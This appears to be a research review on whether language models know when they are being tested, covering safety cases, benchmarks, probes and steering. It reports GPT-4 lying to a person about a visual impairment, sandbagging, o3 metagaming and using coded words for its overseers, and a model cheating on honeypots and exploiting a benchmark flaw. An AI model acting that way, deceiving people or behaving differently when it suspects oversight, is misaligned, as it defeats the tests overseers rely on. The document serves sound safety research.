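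Such measurements can still mislead. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss the failure about nine times in ten. A low failure rate may also come from skill rather than caution, and a simulated pitch may differ from a real one. The usual remedies for these ordinary problems are more runs, better comparisons and a better simulator, but more runs don't help when the model recognises a safety test.

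### Ability and inclination

A high score on a test of situational awareness doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

One reply is that a low score can be useful even if a high one proves little. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind relied on this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), which includes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't intend. Its main steps are:

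1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a very capable human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument does not depend on what the model is inclined to do, which is much harder to establish. It also holds if the model lacks just one of the two abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published their criticisms in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found poor support for its first step, the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. The safety case cites Cotra and Ngo and colleagues for this claim, but the reviewers judged that those sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for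 safety, not that a "basic" level is the right minimum.

This criticism of the threshold seems fair, though it applies less to the general idea, since a model that doesn't know anyone is overseeing it has little reason to hide anything. But a test needs a pass mark, and neither Cotra's spectrum nor that of Ngo and colleagues includes one.

The argument may also not hold for long. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add an ability that the safety case relies on the model not having. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a similar case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent at a company it calls Robot-Corp, and predicts that any future version of the case will drop the part about inability.

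A high score doesn't show what a model is inclined to do, but developers can use it to judge how much to discount good results on their other safety tests. In the example above, a high score would shift their view from the case where a pass cuts the risk to 2% towards the case where a pass leaves it at 10%.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI hard to control. They advise regulators to favour tests of deceptive behaviour over tests of self-knowledge, because a model can pass self-knowledge tests from memory. That is a good objection, but a situationally aware model might recognise that it is being tested for deception, so these tests can't replace measuring situational awareness.

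### Asking a model about itself

The simplest way to test self-knowledge is to ask, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did in 2022. They concluded that the models of the day were "not aware of at least some basic details regarding themselves or their training procedures", a finding that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* quotes in calling the evidence inconclusive. The finding is now history, since GPT-4 got most of the same questions right a year later. (The review credits the GPT-4 result to another group, but Ngo and colleagues report it as their own.)

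Two anecdotes from the same period suggest that a quiz can miss how a model uses what it knows about itself. When a user prompted GPT-3.5 to output the source code at its own web address, it made up code that called a large language model much like itself. An early version of GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a person that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 was using a fact about itself to decide what to do. Ngo and colleagues caution that some of their examples come from prompts that encouraged the model to reason about itself.

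### Seven imaginary chatbots

Berglund and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can act on something it has only read about, such as a safety test described in its training data. This resembles ordinary contamination, where a model has already seen the answers to an exam, except that here the model has seen only a description of the exam and must understand the description well enough to use it.

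To test this kind of out-of-context reasoning, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of Pangolin and the six other invented chatbots, without any sample replies. They then asked each model to answer 100 questions as each chatbot would, using prompts that named the chatbot but never mentioned the task.

In Experiment 1a, the largest GPT-3 model was fine-tuned on 300 copies of each description and got at most 6% of the answers right, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task. Training on the data five times instead of once didn't help.

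For Experiment 1b, they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They also added sample replies from three other chatbots, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These samples raised accuracy further when combined with the paraphrases, but did not help without them. A plausible reason is that real facts reach a model in many wordings, and 300 identical sentences may teach it only to repeat the sentence.

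Performance is very uneven, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of correct answers for one prompt format after training on both paraphrases and samples.

| Chatbot | Its task | Largest GPT-3 model | Smallest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always give the same set phrase | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
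| Narwhal | Name the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out a name | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Reply in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Most of the small model's success came from Quokka, whose task is to recite a sentence included in the description. The largest model's average also ranged from 5% to 42% across seven prompt formats, so any single percentage depends as much on the wording of the test as on the model.

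A follow-up test measured separately whether models knew a chatbot's task and whether they could carry it out. Even the smallest models learned to say what the task was almost perfectly when asked. They were much worse at carrying it out, and this was where model size mattered. In the Brad Pitt story, this would be like being able to repeat what the newspaper said about the medicine but not going to look for it.

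Experiment 1c added a step by replacing the chatbot's name in the prompt with a description, such as "Latent's AI assistant". Some training documents linked Latent, a fictitious company, to Pangolin, and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked Latent to German. The best model scored 9%. Nearly all the success came from the German task, which GPT-3 models performed on most questions under one particular prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning could explain this, since nothing in the prompt suggested German. That seems right for this task, but one task is limited evidence that models can combine facts in general.

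Their second experiment dealt with a problem for any model learning about itself, which is that much of what people write about AI is out of date or wrong. They attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news sources, and gave the model evidence about 40 of them that showed which source to trust. When one source was right three times out of four, the model sided with it 92% of the time on the other 20 chatbots. However, the model only had to recall the better source's description, not act on it.

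Berglund and colleagues did not let these models reason in writing before answering. Written reasoning makes the task easier, but overseers can read it, and the researchers wanted to know what a model could do without alerting anyone. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what those models can do, though the distinction between recalling a description and acting on it still applies.

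### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) is meant to cover the whole cluster of abilities, whereas the chatbot experiments isolate one. Laine and colleagues released it in 2024, with over 13,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD's tasks include reporting facts about oneself, recognising text that one has written, identifying whether one is in deployment, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. The instruction to answer in German if you are an AI and in English if you aren't tests the last of these.

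The factual questions cover details such as the model's name, its number of parameters and how it was trained. In other questions, the model reads a piece of text and has to say whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. Each of these questions is stored with its right and wrong answers, so marking is easy.

Claude 3 Opus got the best result that Li and colleagues report, about two-thirds of the maximum score, but its detailed descriptions of itself were weak. They also say that models like it beat random guessing by a large margin and are getting closer to human experts. Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, so we can't infer from its score how today's models would do. Li and colleagues complain that researchers seldom repeat tests of awareness as new models come out, and give OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of neglected models.

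SAD's questions have stayed useful longer than its scores. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses its questions about evaluation and deployment, unchanged, to study both what models answer and what happens inside them. It also checks for contamination, meaning that a model saw the questions in training, which is a sensible precaution two years after the dataset's release. The check uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Unusually low perplexity on the published questions would suggest contamination.

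SAD might measure just general ability rather than situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues note that its scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and they count the study as weak evidence against situational awareness. The correlation doesn't seem to support that conclusion, because a model needs general knowledge to understand its own situation, so scores on a good test should correlate somewhat with MMLU scores. Even a nearly perfect correlation would show only that SAD adds little to MMLU, not that models lack situational awareness.

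SAD also has no task that requires a model to run itself or simulate doing so, as *The Self-Execution Benchmark* points out. A model would have to do this to predict how it would respond to a question. A model could know its name, its maker and its training date and still be bad at predicting what it will do.

### Finding the settings

Phuong and colleagues test situational awareness with tasks rather than questions. They place a model in a restricted environment as an agent that can take actions such as running code, and it must reason about its own set-up to succeed. The reviewers call the behaviour these tasks test "constraint-lifting".

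A task of this kind might give an agent a file too long for the memory limit in its own settings. An agent that understood it was a program running under those settings could find them, raise the limit and read the file. An agent that had only learned to say "I am a language model" would keep failing to read it. The instructions needn't mention language models, so the agent has to supply the relevant fact about itself.

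*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides the situational awareness needed for such a safety case into three parts. The model must know facts about language models and their deployment, be able to relate those facts to its objectives, and actively seek information about its current deployment and oversight. Because the third part requires the model to act, a model that could investigate its oversight but had no reason to would lack situational awareness on this definition. None of the parts explicitly mentions telling a test from real use, although a model that looked into its oversight might well find out whether it was being tested.

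The models that Phuong and colleagues tested did poorly. Uuk and colleagues consider this study the best designed of the 19. Three members of Uuk's team rated each study on whether it measures what it claims to, covers the whole ability and produces results that carry over to real use. They gave Phuong and colleagues' situational awareness tests the top rating on the first two and a caution on the third.

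Barrett and colleagues call the situational awareness tests narrow, which is hard to reconcile with a top rating for coverage. They asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. On that basis, the results moderately support the claim that current models don't reliably do the particular things these tasks require, but only weakly support the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

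The outside reviewers seem to have the stronger argument. A model in real use may have tools, stored notes and a long working history that the test environment didn't provide. Uuk and colleagues argue that failure in a restricted setting weakens claims about what models can do in less restricted ones, but it weakens them only a little, because the restrictions may have prevented the model from finding out where it was.

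*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, lists deceptive alignment as one of four areas of risk in which Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reached none of the "critical capability levels" at which Google considers an ability dangerous, but it "showed some ability in all four areas". This result is too coarse to show how the model did on situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues say it is unclear whether the safety case played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

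### One body of evidence, two verdicts

Reviewers of much the same studies disagree about what they show. Li and colleagues see "increasingly refined situational awareness" and a strongly positive trend. Uuk and colleagues judge situational awareness "weakly implausible" in models released up to mid-2025, meaning that the evidence leans against it, not that it has a low probability.

Li and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues disagree partly because they interpret individual studies differently. Li and colleagues cite Phuong and colleagues in support of "broad situational-parsing competence", although the models in that study failed. They also say an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024) showed that models can predict their own future answers better than other models can. Uuk and colleagues count the same experiment against situational awareness because the ability didn't carry over reliably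 to other tasks. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model could have some privileged knowledge of itself that works only on simple questions. Whether that counts as situational awareness depends on how much one expects the term to cover.

The negative verdict depends on how the evidence is scored. When Uuk and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter scoring, "weakly implausible" became "highly implausible". More generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". Situational awareness was the only one of their eight properties whose rating could switch between implausible and plausible in this way. Their evidence also comes from well before the current generation of models, so it can't show that those models lack the ability.

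### What the tests miss

A model may answer a question about itself correctly by reciting a memorised fact. For example, developers often train a model to give its name and maker. Uuk and colleagues consider memorisation the main unsolved problem with the studies that find situational awareness. A model that recognises a well-known benchmark may remember it from training, and a model that describes its own behaviour may be filling in a template. Tasks that require action help, because a model can't, for instance, raise a memory limit by reciting a fact. But it may still have memorised what to do, since people write about how to configure AI agents, and Phuong and colleagues made their tasks public.

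A wrong answer can also be misleading, because a model might have read a fact about itself in one order and fail a question that needs it in the other. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" became no more likely to name Smith when asked who the mayor had been. Some questions, as Li and colleagues point out, have no undisputed answer, so they are hard to mark fairly.

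A prompt can give a model much of the information that a test is meant to check for. For example, the question "As a language model, how were you trained?" identifies the model as a language model. Berglund and colleagues describe a prompt that identifies the task as an alignment test and includes the name of the paper it comes from, which makes it easy for a model to recall the paper's contents. Nobody would provide such a reminder in real use, so high scores on direct questions may overstate what a model would notice unaided. But a model given no hint may fail because it didn't consider its own situation, even though it could have reasoned about it well.

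The most awkward possibility is that a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that understood its situation might realise that a low score would make its developers less wary, and it would then have more reason to fail a test of situational awareness than any other test. Barrett and colleagues object that the DeepMind safety case doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Sandbagging damages a safety case more than it damages most other uses of a test. A high score is fairly trustworthy unless the model has memorised the answers, because a model can't easily fake an ability it doesn't have. But the inability argument rests on low scores, which a capable model could produce deliberately. To rule out sandbagging, the developers would need to know that the model couldn't recognise the test or see why failing might help it, which is close to what they were trying to find out.

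This circularity is a less serious problem than it looks, because a model would have to conceal its ability consistently, across many tasks and from early in its development, and weaker models may be unable to. This is one attraction of the approach taken by Berglund and colleagues, who looked for an ingredient of situational awareness that improves gradually with model size, so that researchers could measure it in small models and anticipate the full ability. The reliability of that forecast depends on how closely the ingredient is tied to the full ability.

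Researchers can also look inside the model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* applies probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to the same SAD questions that the model answers. If a probe could separate test prompts from real ones while the model reported no difference, developers would have reason to distrust the model's answer. They couldn't be sure that the model was hiding anything, because the probe might be detecting a formatting difference that the model never uses. Barrett and colleagues doubt that any set of behavioural tests could by itself provide enough assurance for high-stakes decisions.

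## Can current models tell when they are being tested, and does it change what they do?

When asked, current models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance, and some mention unprompted, while working, that they might be in a test. Recognising a test has made some models behave better and others worse, and telling a model that it is in a test has sometimes had no effect on its behaviour.

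Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, by asking the model, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examining the activity inside its network. The three methods often give different results.

### Sorting transcripts

The usual experiment on detection follows *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), for which Joe Needham and colleagues gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Some recorded tests and others recorded real use. A model reads each transcript and answers questions about which kind it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, build on this design and combine a model's answers about a transcript into one score:

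P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the model answers "test" and 0 if it answers "real use".

Both groups report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of counting correct answers, because a model that called everything a test would get every test right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher P(eval) than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. If three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2, the test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A model that guessed or called everything a test would get about 0.5.

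The highest score among Needham and colleagues' nine frontier models was also 0.83. On agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, the highest score was 0.95. Needham and colleagues also had people do the task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a human score of 0.819 from that paper as the benchmark for its own study, which uses only chats. Comparing 0.83 with 0.819 doesn't show that models have overtaken people, because the 0.83 includes agentic transcripts.

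Newer models are generally better at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Between each company's oldest and newest models, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose the most, but the comparison starts with Haiku, its line of small models, so size may explain some of the difference.

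The wording of the questions affects these scores. Needham and colleagues chose five questions from a pool of 28 because they worked well for their cost on GPT-4.1, and used them for every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set can understate another model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose up to five questions separately for each model.

One model can give opposite answers about the same transcript, depending on the question. GPT-5.4 almost never classed transcripts from two work-like benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but nearly always did when asked where the task came from. Both answers are defensible, since people can build a benchmark out of real work.

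Scores can also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real conversations from each of the six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in P(eval), when it should have accounted for none. If a study takes most of its real conversations from one company's models, its scores may partly measure whether the judge can recognise that company's style.

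Asking a model whether a transcript is a test can also make it more likely to judge that it is. AUROC corrects for this if the effect is equal for tests and real conversations, but not if it mainly affects ambiguous real conversations. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues say that neither they nor anyone before them has tested this assumption. They treat the result as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unasked. That is reasonable if the model is honest and the questions suit it.

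### Do models just react to artificial-looking prompts?

Test questions often have recognizable features, such as a multiple-choice format, oddly formal wording, or content familiar from a published benchmark. A model could learn to sort prompts by these features without understanding what a test is for.

Nayan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They first repeated the transcript experiment on 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size raised them by only about 0.07.

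They then used a set of 5,733 prompts, compiled by another researcher, that varies format independently of purpose. Some prompts from real use are laid out like a benchmark, and some tests are written casually. A model that judges by layout will mistake the first kind for tests and fail to recognize the second kind as tests.

Several models did about as well as guessing when prompts were laid out like benchmarks. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. They recognised more than 90% of the tests in this layout, but also mistook nearly all the real prompts for tests. The best score for any model on these prompts was 0.622. In a separate experiment, neutral paraphrases of questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models.

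Sensitivity to format, then, explains much of the apparent awareness in small models, but it may explain less in larger ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for suspecting a test into format, memory of a known benchmark, and inference from context, and reports a shift from format towards context as models grow. For example, a model might infer that it is being tested because a company's files contain exactly the temptation a safety researcher would plant there.

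Even this doesn't require self-knowledge. In the transcript experiment, the model is like someone reading another person's exam paper. People also do the task well, although nobody is testing them as language models. A high score shows that a model knows what tests look like, but not that it would take the self-locating step in Berglund and colleagues' definition and apply this knowledge to its own case.

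A test score can mislead developers whether or not the model has self-knowledge, but self-knowledge matters when they try to fix the problem. Changing the test's layout may be enough if the model is reacting to layout, but a model that understands that developers test models like it may find new clues in the revised test.

### What models write while they work

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Making such remarks is closer to self-knowledge than sorting transcripts is, because the model is commenting on its own task.

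In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment". A follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), measured how often such remarks appeared at different points in o3's training. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tasks. On capability tests the rate stayed at zero, so the model hadn't just started calling everything an alignment test.

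The earlier study also found that such reasoning causally affected how often o3 misbehaved.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya place these remarks in a wider category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. In one of their scenarios, o3 learns that it is being tested and that scoring above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold will prevent deployment. Over training, reasoning about the test increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

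This is hard to explain by layout alone, because the two prompts differ mainly in what a high score would lead to. The model seems to have responded to their meaning. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the general increase in metagaming either, since metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same.

The effects of later training, including alignment training, varied widely by scenario. The table compares o3 near the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released.

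| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure |
| A quiz where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| A log with readings above the permitted limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out two possible explanations for the apparent success in the last row. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. They were still working on a way to tell which.

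Anthropic has reported higher rates of stated test awareness than OpenAI did for o3. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its published report on the model's tests) describes the rate rising from 20% to 80% over training. Apollo Research had earlier found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about tests in up to a third of its runs on some scheming scenarios. These percentages come from different scenarios, so they don't form a single trend.

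Chinese models also appear to have changed quickly, going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Chow (2026) reports this finding by the lab Neo Research in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. The DeepSeek model's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional.

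Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time. Even when a model does mention oversight, the wording can be hard to spot. As training went on, o3 used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever was judging it. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find terms like these.

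A model can also wrongly suspect a test during real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. Such suspicion is much more common in situations that resemble a safety test. Hsu and Arnesen, also at OpenAI, studied six models in real Codex sessions comparable to a test of whether models heed warnings. The models wrote that they were in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

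### Looking inside the network

Probes look for differences between tests and real use in a network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer they computed the average difference:

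v = (1/16) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the list of activations after the "real user" version of pair i and aᵢ⁻ is the list after the "evaluator" version. This gives a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations point in that direction. A low score means that the prompt resembles the "evaluator" versions.

Every model's probe, at its best layer, scored above 0.7 AUROC at distinguishing real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. That is better than chance but far from reliable, and choosing the best of many layers inflates the score. At some layers, the probes did worse than chance.

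Heidari and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.4, read the six models' answers and rate any stated awareness of being tested from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. These ratings had little relation to how test-like the probe scored each prompt. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a probe pointing in a random direction. A developer could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which of the two measures they used.

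This could mean that models often register a test without mentioning it, or that the probe picks up other differences between the real conversations and the benchmark questions, such as subject, tone and length. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that probes trained on benchmarks and chats mostly track format, although probes can detect purpose when trained on prompts that vary the two separately. In their own experiments, mainly on two small Gemma models, probes still scored above 0.98 after rewording that had pushed models' answers below chance. If those probes do track purpose, the models had information about the test that they did not use when asked.

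Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. So the direction affects what models write about tests, even though it doesn't predict which prompts will lead them to mention being tested. Steering too strongly disrupts a model's output, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

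Anthropic has suppressed its own models' representations of being tested to see whether the models would behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card as part of the evidence that steering or suppressing such representations changes behaviour that matters for safety.

According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in the discussion under *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed several directions one at a time. Suppressing the one that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced stated awareness. Suppressing the others, or random directions used as controls, had much smaller effects. With the testing direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without any intervention, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

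The random controls make it unlikely that suppression simply damaged the model, but it is less clear what the direction represents. A contrast between testing and conversation might also capture whether a situation is fictional or a request is suspicious, and a model that no longer represents a request as suspicious might well behave worse for that reason alone. The result still shows that a test score can depend on an internal signal that may be weaker or absent in real use.

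Heidari and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that report evaluation awareness. They also describe a case from an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator thought its own results were unreliable.

### Guessing what the test is for

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how well six models heed warnings they come across during long tasks, in tests and in similar situations from anonymised Codex sessions. All six did worse in the tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Safety researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, that models behave better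 in tests than in real use.

The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, several times as often as in real use. But their success depended much more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they thought they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's instruction has good reason to ignore it.

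These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to respect the warning might have been more likely to guess that respecting it was the test's objective. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it.

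This is the best evidence so far that recognising a test and changing one's behaviour are separate matters. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that six models is a small sample and that the real situations match the test only approximately. If the real warnings were easier to understand, for example, that rather than awareness would explain some of the gap.

Nayan and colleagues also found that framing has mixed effects. They gave 35 open models harmful requests, either unchanged or with an added sentence about the context. The models complied with 18.0% of the unchanged requests. Telling them that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced it to 13.2%. The two sentences should have had opposite effects if models behaved well only when they thought they were being tested, so perhaps both just suggested that the answer mattered.

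Calling a situation hypothetical made some models less careful. Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 points. In a separate set of 2,587 matched pairs, a small DeepSeek model outright refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. But most of the drop in refusals was offset by more ambiguous answers, and the compliance rate hardly changed.

A recent Anthropic model fits the original worry better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous author peralice (2026), describes a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

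The author calls the work very tentative, and its result comes from comparing behaviour on a single task. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the added line also hints at what the test measures. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, against about 30% for the next best model. But it also exploited an unplanted flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. Its low rate on honeypots may therefore partly reflect skill at recognising them, though one ordinary task isn't enough to be sure.

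Given these results, developers can't apply a standard correction to test scores, such as assuming that a model is somewhat worse than its score suggests. Hsu and Arnesen's models were better than their scores suggested, and Fable 5.2 may be worse.

### Making tests more like real use

One response is to remove the cues that reveal a test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes basing test scenarios on real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. The company accepts that its models may still recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure, and it plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside the tests.

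OpenAI goes further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using conversations that people had with an earlier model. Its researchers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation fixed and let the new model continue it. The user's requests are real, so there is no invented scenario for the model to recognise. Because the conversations are a sample of ordinary use, the method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for.

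One weakness of this method is that another model still wrote part of each conversation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original writer still influenced P(eval) even after they replaced up to nine of the last messages. Tools are a bigger problem. If the original model searched a database, the simulation has to invent results for the new model's searches. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these results can reveal the simulation. However, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* notes that errors and unexpected changes to files arouse suspicion in real use too.

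That comment suggests a more modest aim for test designers. Ivanov argues that models may suspect a test all the time, provided they can't tell which situations are tests. A model that always suspects a test has no reason to behave differently in one. He says his own alignment tests, called LURE, were indistinguishable from real use, but this is his own assessment, and a newer model might see a difference.

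OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to check again with each new model, preferably by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. OpenAI has begun tracking that difference directly.

It may be impossible to test realistically for some dangers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between models realizing they are being tested because of the task itself and realizing it because of other features of the scenario. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model that knew how companies currently use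 it could reasonably suspect a test as soon as it read the assignment, however convincing the details were.

Developers can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI says it did this after pausing internal use of a model that works for long periods without supervision. Improvement on those tests was followed by safer behaviour in real use, a link that evaluation awareness could weaken. But these tests cover only failures that someone has noticed.

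Most of these methods depend on records that only the developers have. In a post on evidence from real use, OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations with academics or independent safety organisations. Outside evaluators therefore have to rely more on invented scenarios, which models are most likely to recognise as tests.
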